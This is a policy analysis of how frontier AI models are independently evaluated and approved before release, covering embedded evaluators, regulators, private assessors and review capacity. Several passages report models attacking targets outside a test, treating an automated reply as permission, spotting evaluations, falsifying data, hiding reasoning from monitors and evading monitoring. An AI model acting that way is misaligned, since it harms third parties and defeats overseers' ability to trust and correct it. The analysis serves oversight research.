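OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, because METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement. METR understood informally that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

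METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. Telling whether a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour better would require deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide. Astra raises this concern because it misbehaved less than Sol in OpenAI's tests and was better at hiding misbehaviour when testers told it to.

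### Two tests that disagreed about Astra

Astra did far better than Sol in OpenAI's own test modelled on the July incident, but Sol did better than Astra in UK AISI's pre-release test.

The institute placed each model in a simulation of a very hard hacking exercise, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached a real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off. The institute counted how often each model completed a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside the exercise. Help Net Security reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

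OpenAI's system card, published at release, reports that the institute had earlier found the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when the card appeared, so the two figures probably come from different set-ups, and the difference between them doesn't show that Astra got worse. The card also reports that the number fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly.

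Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An evaluator could count these requests in Astra's favour or treat them as a search for an excuse.

The result is weak evidence of what customers would have encountered, since OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. It is more relevant to whether a developer's own tests can be relied on. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how its infrastructure test related to Astra's training. A model may do well on a test that resembles its training, and only the developer can judge how close the resemblance is. The institute built its scenarios from other recent incidents and saw behaviour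 that OpenAI's test had not brought out.

### Models that recognise a test

The main limitation of UK AISI's result is that Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation. It often considered whether it was, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulated world. If it attacked only when it believed the targets were fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could still attack real ones.

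A model can also look better than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. In one Apollo test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo also found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. A comparison with Sol would have been more useful, but Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning. Because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

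OpenAI can reduce this problem in a way that most outsiders can't. It replayed the conversations from 54,218 tasks that employees had given its coding agents, up to the last step, and had each model produce that step. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, far below the rates in Apollo's scenarios. When OpenAI removed the cases in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

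This comparison, drawn from OpenAI's own logs, is better evidence that Astra had improved than a staged scenario could provide. One weakness is that OpenAI could remove only the cases where a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does. A reviewer with access to the logs could run the same comparison on a different sample of tasks, but a reviewer without access can only accept OpenAI's figure or ignore it.

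Researchers outside the companies are cautious about all such results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI systems, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings that produced them. Anthropic made a related criticism in a November paper, summarised in Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Testers who send one prompt and count refusals can miss a model that refuses at first but complies later in the conversation.

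### What a pass is worth

A test can show that a model has an ability, but it can't easily show that the model lacks one. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and Sol always failed.

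The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The safeguards were off, no human defenders responded, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test probably also made the models look weaker in other ways, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results, which the institute describes as a minimum. Sol's failures are weaker evidence than Astra's successes, because Sol might have succeeded with better tools.

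A variation on the earlier example, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters to an approval system. Suppose developers submit 10,000 models, of which 5% are dangerous. A test that catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones clears 100 dangerous models and 9,025 safe ones. A model that passes therefore has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous (100 in 9,125).

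Now suppose weak elicitation cuts the catch rate to 40%. The test misses 300 dangerous models, so a model that passes still has a 300 in 9,325 chance of being dangerous, or 3.2%. That is well above the 1% limit in the earlier example, which the risk after the first test only slightly exceeds.

The reviewer would have trouble telling the two tests apart by their pass rates, since 91% of models pass the better test and 93% pass the weaker one. No regulator will see 10,000 frontier models, and a few dozen are too few to reveal such a small gap. The reviewer has to estimate the catch rate another way, for example by testing models whose dangerous abilities it already knows about. The developer has probably put more effort into elicitation and may have a good idea of how much the reviewer missed.

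The developer has normally run its own tests first, so it also matters whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes. Suppose the 9,125 models that passed are the ones the developer cleared and submitted. If the reviewer repeats the developer's test, the same 100 dangerous models pass again and the risk stays at 1.1%. If the reviewer uses a test with the same error rates but with errors unrelated to the developer's, it catches about 80 of them and the risk falls to roughly 0.2%. UK AISI's supply chain test was useful partly for this reason. A reviewer who relied on the developer's test methods would lose much of that benefit.

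### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have responded to these problems mainly by offering more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". These evaluators could follow a model through training and read internal records, whereas most outside testers see it shortly before release.

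In a trial from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Few testers working from outside the company could have found that one. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

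OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November for a first round of embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, on agreed models, periods and questions |
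| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; OpenAI and METR have not settled the scope of a second, broader assessment |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

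This gives outsiders much more than they had for Astra. Apollo can see training data, checkpoints and flagged behaviour, and METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying. But Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

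Apollo may publish its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence behind them, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. Readers would therefore at least know where the evidence had gaps.

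Von Arx and several former OpenAI researchers say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio. The critics are right that the programme falls short, since an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would find the job difficult. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce comes closest to examining the release decision, with plans to study in early 2027 how OpenAI uses evaluation results when deciding whether to release a model.

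Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. When it announced the choice, it had not settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that both developers were seeking strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic disputes that this was true of all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve new firms' reports at first.

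All of this access depends on contracts that the developer can decline to renew. A pre-approval law could make access a condition of release, so a developer that refused would lose sales, but reviewers would still need to know what to ask for.

### Making the developer prove its case

A safety case gives them somewhere to start. The developer states a claim, such as that a model will not covertly work against it, and divides the claim into smaller ones with evidence for each. Apollo's assessment has a similar structure. It will examine whether OpenAI can support four claims:

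- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims depend on one another. The fourth would be difficult to defend for a model like Astra, which can keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. That also weakens the third, because a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt. The second depends on the model not recognising the tests. OpenAI could reply that its production monitors check a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and that highly destructive actions would expose the model. But it concedes that deliberately poor work on safety research can look just like an honest mistake.

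A safety case shifts the burden of proof only if unanswered questions count against the developer. Apollo's reports will list questions it could not assess. At present, such a list is a warning to readers. If a rule required a convincing case before release, the list would be a reason to refuse approval, and the developer would want to grant more access to shorten it.

The method is less effective at catching omissions, because a reviewer can find weaknesses in the evidence a developer presents but may never learn about a bad result the developer leaves out. Khan suggests that developers file a confidential, unredacted report with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions. This would address redactions but not material the developer never included in the report.

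### Penalties and whistleblowers

Lawmakers could also penalize developers for dishonesty. Anthropic's framework would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required evaluations, and it would require developers to certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework. Civil penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue.

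Such penalties work best against outright lies about test results. They do little when a developer never runs a test that might embarrass it, or chooses the more flattering of two defensible methods. If OpenAI had reported only the 11.3-hour figure for Sol, a court might not have found the statement misleading, because that figure follows METR's standard rule. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to report results under every reasonable scoring rule.

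Often only an employee can discover that a developer's statement is false. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous internal channels for concerns, forbid retaliation against people who report in good faith, and ban contracts that prevent such reports. An employee who knew about an omitted result could then tell the agency without asking the developer's permission.

A dispute at OpenAI shows a possible limit to the protection. In October, the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that account, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If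 that is true, embedded evaluation would be less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Anthropic's proposal would protect reports to the agency, federal authorities or "other appropriate recipients". It is unclear whether a private evaluator such as METR would qualify. If it didn't, an employee could lawfully warn a government official about a missing test but risk being fired for telling the evaluator who was trying to find it.

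## Whether reviewers have the staff, skill and independence

Access to a developer's records helps only if the reviewer has staff who can interpret them and is able to report a bad result without risking its budget. Among public bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union (EU), those with the most expertise have no power over releases, and the only one with real power is short of staff.

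### The reviewers that exist today

The obvious American candidate is CAISI, which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center, whose parent agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements, such as those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. No developer has to take part or act on the findings. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, found no convincing legal basis for the president to make testing compulsory. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in 2023, but they doubt that its power to collect information from industry lets the government make a company hand over a model.

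CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. But CAISI employs some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

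UK AISI has roughly 100 employees, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), though UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff alone. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Transformer points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. That comparison may be a little unfair to CAISI, since developers decide what goes into a system card. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell it how they train their models.

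The European Commission's AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, order extra safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The office can intervene, but developers don't need its permission to release a model. It first used its new powers on 29 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information on security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

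Very few people do this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives the size of the unit that evaluates frontier models. The Commission's own figure is slightly higher, at over 40 people in an office of more than 140, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across that unit and a second one that handles compliance, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. That would bring the two units to around 110. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

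METR and Apollo Research have the right skills but are small. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* notes that developers can limit the two groups' access or stop using them.

Developers' own safety teams are hard to compare with these bodies by headcount, because ordinary engineering teams do much of the relevant work. The developers' main advantages are familiarity with the model and far higher pay. The FDA's drug centre is easier to count, with more than 5,000 employees before the government cut staff in 2025. It approves about 50 new drugs a year, but the same people also oversee trials, generic medicines and side effects, so staff per new drug is a poor measure of how many people a review takes. The kind of work is a more useful comparison, since FDA reviewers mostly check data that companies have gathered by settled methods, while CAISI and UK AISI have to invent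 many of their tests.

### What more money would buy

The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June, would authorise about $100 million a year for CAISI. IFP, a Washington think tank, has estimated how much money the agency would need to do the work assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The table compares these sums with the others under discussion.

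| Annual sum | What it represents |
|---|---|
| About $15 million | CAISI's funds for 2026 |
| $20 million | The most that House rules allowed in a separate bill giving CAISI a legal basis |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited CAISI that runs basic evaluations |
| $27 million | The administration's request for 2027 |
| $80 million to $90 million | UK AISI's budget, as implied by Associated Press and Transformer |
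| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a CAISI equipped to do everything in the plan |
| About $100 million | The Obernolte-Trahan draft |
| $850 million | What the US would spend if it matched Britain's share of government spending |

The draft would therefore bring CAISI roughly level with UK AISI. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Its $84 million plan allots $52 million to four lines of work, enough for roughly 150 such employees if nearly all of it is spent on staff. At the same proportions, $100 million would pay for fewer than 200.

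An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, and a later appropriations bill has to provide it. The bill in the second row is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee advanced in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Some members wanted to authorise closer to $100 million, but a rule barred them from exceeding the appropriators' ceiling.

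In her commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Khan argues that computing power would not be the main limit at $100 million a year, because running a model for tests is cheap compared with training one. Specialists and secure computers for classified work would be the expensive items. IFP's plan is consistent with this, since it sets aside only about 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing.

### Hiring the few people who know how

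The US and UK governments offer similar pay. IFP plans for a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, although special rules allow more for senior researchers. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, or about $195,000. The New York Times reports that many of these staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". EU pay scales are also rigid, which has slowed hiring in Brussels, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

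OpenAI proposes that CAISI use the flexible hiring rules Congress created for the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor factories. Khan replies that these rules would make hiring faster without closing the pay gap. The pool of candidates is also small enough that governments recruit from each other. Friederike Grosse-Holz left UK AISI for the EU's safety unit, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

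Most people who know how frontier training works learned it at a frontier developer, and many will go back to one. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. People also move in the other direction. *Trust but Verify*, the study of California's law by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, credits a writer who is now at Anthropic and an adviser who is at OpenAI.

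This doesn't show that any of them gave a biased opinion, but a reviewer who hopes to be hired by OpenAI may hesitate to refuse its model. Khan recommends recusal rules, barriers against conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods before staff can join a company they have reviewed. The drawback of a long cooling-off period is that people who have already accepted lower pay must also delay their return to higher pay. A government could compensate them for the wait, though none of the sums above obviously includes money for that.

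Industry experience can also be a political liability. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

Security clearances further limit who can do the reviews. The government's advantage over private evaluators is what it knows about weapons and foreign hackers, and much of that is classified. American clearances normally require citizenship, which excludes many AI researchers working in the United States. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce through which CAISI can borrow some expertise from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Khan thinks a proper review process would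 need more, including clearances for CAISI's own staff and formal arrangements for other agencies to send it classified data. She suspects that sharing the intelligence may be harder than gathering it.

### Tests that do not exist yet

Even a well-staffed reviewer would lack accepted tests for two of the gravest risks. One is loss of control, where a model acts against its operators and they cannot stop it. The other is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI evaluate both, but Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure either.

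UK AISI can test hacking ability by building a network and seeing whether the model breaks in. Loss of control is harder to test because testers must predict how a model will behave in conditions they have not foreseen, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. For self-improvement, a tester can time a model on a research task, but someone must then estimate how much faster the whole field would move and decide how much of a speedup would be dangerous.

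Even simpler tests of AI agents take work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent made the correct booking, so they miss serious mistakes it made along the way. To find these, a tester has to examine every step, which takes far more labour.

OpenAI suggests that CAISI develop measurements of self-improvement together with developers, academics and national security agencies, and that developers supply some of the data. Excluding developers would be foolish because they know the subject best, but the people who choose the measurement also decide, in effect, which models count as dangerous. If CAISI adopted a test that every current model passes comfortably, a strict law would have little effect. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts check them and leaving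 the final text to the public body.

Until such tests exist, an official who must approve or refuse a model on these grounds would rely mostly on judgment, so it matters more who the official is and whom they answer to.

### Letting the developer's staff act for the regulator

Aviation regulators faced the same shortage of experts and dealt with it by relying on the manufacturers' engineers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it cannot examine every part itself, so for decades it has authorised certain company employees to make findings on its behalf.

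The FAA once individually chose the engineers who checked Boeing's designs on its behalf, and they reported to it directly. Since 2009 Boeing has run its own unit for this work under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing pays and manages the unit's members, though they still act for the FAA. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had roughly 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had fewer than 50.

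Boeing had added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and information about it was scattered across many documents.

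The House Transportation Committee's final report in September 2020 described problems inside Boeing's unit. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to MCAS and called the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging.

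Congress kept the delegation system but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual members of a manufacturer's unit, and it can penalise managers who interfere with them. It may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

A similar arrangement for AI would have OpenAI employees certify, on CAISI's behalf, that a model's safeguards meet a federal standard. OpenAI would pay the reviewers' salaries, which would avoid the pay gap, and the reviewers could see internal records without negotiating a contract. Delegation also has a respectable record in aviation, which became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it.

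Delegation works best for routine findings under settled standards, though. It failed on the 737 MAX, where MCAS was a new feature whose danger depended on how people would respond to it. Most important questions about a frontier model are like that. The FAA had decades of experience and still delegated a decision it should have kept. CAISI is much smaller and would be choosing what to delegate before it had settled standards. The dispute over the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October, whatever the truth of it, also suggests that staff might hesitate to pass bad news to an outsider.

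### Private assessors and the problem of who pays

A government could instead accredit private firms to do the reviewing, as the Obernolte-Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act would with their licensed verifiers.

Assessors' independence is usually weak because the developer chooses and pays them. There are about five frontier developers, so an assessor that loses one as a client loses about a fifth of the market. Without anyone lying, a developer can ask several firms how they would treat an awkward result and hire the most lenient one. For example, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, and a developer could prefer firms that use the most convenient scoring rule. Credit ratings had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies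 gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

Under random assignment, the regulator picks an assessor at random from an approved list, and the developer has to accept it. Under pooled funding, all developers pay into a common fund, which pays every assessor a fixed fee whatever the result. The regulator can also rate assessors by repeating a sample of their work and publishing how often they were right.

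*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment that combined these remedies in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hire the auditors who measure their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the readings. False reports that a factory met the standard fell by 80%, and the factories responded by polluting less.

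The Gujarat results are strong evidence that auditors respond to who pays them. They will probably apply only partly to AI, because technicians in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and measure the gas again, while a second team assessing a model for loss of control might reach a different answer without either team being dishonest. Random assignment also needs enough qualified firms. If only three can test models for biological weapons risks, choosing among them at random offers little protection.

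The FDA already uses a version of pooled funding. A drug company pays more than $4 million to file an application that includes clinical data, and such fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of the agency's human drug work. Critics say this makes the FDA treat companies as customers, but a company seeking US approval cannot choose a more lenient agency. Five developers could cover a $100 million budget for CAISI by paying $20 million each.

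#### State bills and the White House accord

American lawmakers have tended to create a market for assessors before dealing with the risk that developers will shop for a lenient one. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage, and so a strong reason to look for whichever body certified most easily. The attorney general's main remedy would have been to revoke a lax certifier's designation, probably after the harm was done.

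The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require people who carry out AI audits that state law mandates to enrol with a state agency and observe limits on their financial ties to the companies they audit. The register, along with public reports of auditors' misconduct, would help a regulator identify bad auditors, but developers would still choose their own auditors from the rest.

Illinois's SB 315 is one of several frontier safety laws that followed California's SB 53. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would replace the California, New York and Illinois laws with federal rules, and Trahan's office listed auditing, transparency and whistleblower protection among the standards it wanted to move to the federal level, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). OpenAI's blueprint, which includes annual audits, also builds on these three laws.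 None of these measures involves deciding whether to release a particular model.

The first large group of outside auditors may come from a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, which Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters. They also committed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by the same date to review compliance.

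The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they would presumably check. Each company hires its own auditor, and the published terms neither require the auditor to publish anything nor give it any say over releases. By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. The accord may still be useful because it creates paid work for firms that a later law could accredit, but those firms' first clients are the companies whose releases they might later have to refuse to approve.

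### One government body or several assessors

Khan questions whether private assessors are necessary. The American government uses accredited private firms to check the security of cloud services because there are far too many services for officials to examine. There are only about five frontier developers, so that reason largely disappears. Government staff could do the reviews themselves, which might be quicker than building an industry from nothing. They would not depend on the developers for fees, and they could work close to the classified information. She accepts that the workload may grow as developers release more versions, and that a mix of government and private reviewers might then make sense.

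OpenAI's preference for several evaluators over a single gatekeeper suits its own interests, but CAISI's recent history supports that preference. In June the administration ordered the agency to stop publishing its model assessments, and a letter of 26 June on the website of Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports of the order with two senior White House officials. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over temporarily. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

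The administration said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the agency more attention and money. Michael Kratsios, one of the two officials the transferred staff would report to, had told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice while the agency publishes nothing.

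Private assessors would still face some of this pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could revoke their licences, so an administration that wanted lenient reviews could pressure all of them. A law can protect a public agency to some degree by giving it a permanent mandate and requiring it to publish its findings. The AI Security and Innovation Act would provide the mandate. It would also commission a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with delaying a product.

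Using both a government body and a private assessor could limit the damage if one of them failed, depending on how the law combined their decisions. Suppose each catches 80% of dangerous models and their errors are unrelated. If a developer needs approval from both, 4% of dangerous models get through (0.2 × 0.2). If approval from either is enough, 36% get through, because a dangerous model is stopped only when both reviewers catch it (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%).

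If political pressure led the government body to approve everything, the private assessor would still stop 80% of dangerous models where the law requires both approvals, but every dangerous model would get through where one is enough. However, the stricter rule would wrongly hold back nearly 10% of safe models, compared with 0.25% under the looser one, and developers would press hard for a quick appeal.

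## How review keeps up with frequent model updates

The number of reviewers an agency needs also depends on how often developers submit models and how long each review takes. A law can set the length of a review. The number of submissions depends on how fast developers work and on which of their updates count as new models.

### How often developers release models

Four American developers released 44 major models between January and 18 November 2026, according to a count in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). OpenAI released 14, Anthropic 12, Google 11 and Meta 7, and 12 of the 44 appeared in the last six weeks. The count leaves out xAI and includes small, cheap models as well as flagships. One launch can add several entries, as when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna.

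The Chinese outlet 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) counted only flagships and found eight from Anthropic and six from OpenAI up to 22 September, or one every 19 days on average. Anthropic's average gap fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 days in the second. The article attributes the faster pace to AI now helping to build AI, citing Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. That may be part of the reason, but Anthropic also added a second flagship line, Fable, in June, which shortens the average gap even if research goes no faster.

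Releases also come in clusters. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released seven models between 9 and 18 November, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). An agency could not have planned for these releases from the developers' forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Google had released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days but still had not released the flagship it had promised for June.

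The research organisation Epoch AI measures how long each leading model stays ahead, using an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. A 30-day review would take up about 61% of that time, and a 45-day review about 92%.

These percentages depend on Epoch counting any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00 and the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.29, but the uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide. If Epoch counted only clear differences, some leads would last longer and a review would take up a smaller share of them.

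The percentages also apply only to a developer that waits while its rivals don't. If every developer has to wait 30 days, every release moves back 30 days and each leader keeps its seven-week lead. But a developer that waits 45 days when a rival waits 30 loses 15 days, almost a third of a typical lead. Competitors would therefore care a great deal about the order in which an agency reviews their models, and foreign developers outside the rule would gain from any wait.

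### How many reviews run at once

Little's law, a basic result about queues, gives the average number of items in a system:

reviews in progress = reviews arriving per day × days each review takes.

If each of the roughly five frontier developers submitted one model every eight weeks, reviewers would receive about 32 models a year. Anthropic released Opus models at close to that pace, on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* lists three model families at a slightly slower pace, in April, July and early September. If each review took 30 days, an average of 2.7 would be in progress at once (32.5 × 30 ÷ 365), and at 45 days the average would be 4.

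The average holds however irregularly the models arrive, but it doesn't show how many reviews overlap at the busiest times. If each of the seven November models had needed a 30-day review, all seven reviews would have overlapped.

Whether the agency keeps up depends on how many teams it has. The table shows the average time a model would wait for a free team, assuming that each team reviews one model at a time, and that developers submit models at random times and don't release them until the review ends.

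| Review teams | Wait before a 30-day review starts | Wait before a 45-day review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 3 | About 37 days | Grows without limit |
| 4 | About 5 days | Grows without limit |
| 5 | About 1 day | About 13 days |
| 6 | Less than a day | About 4 days |

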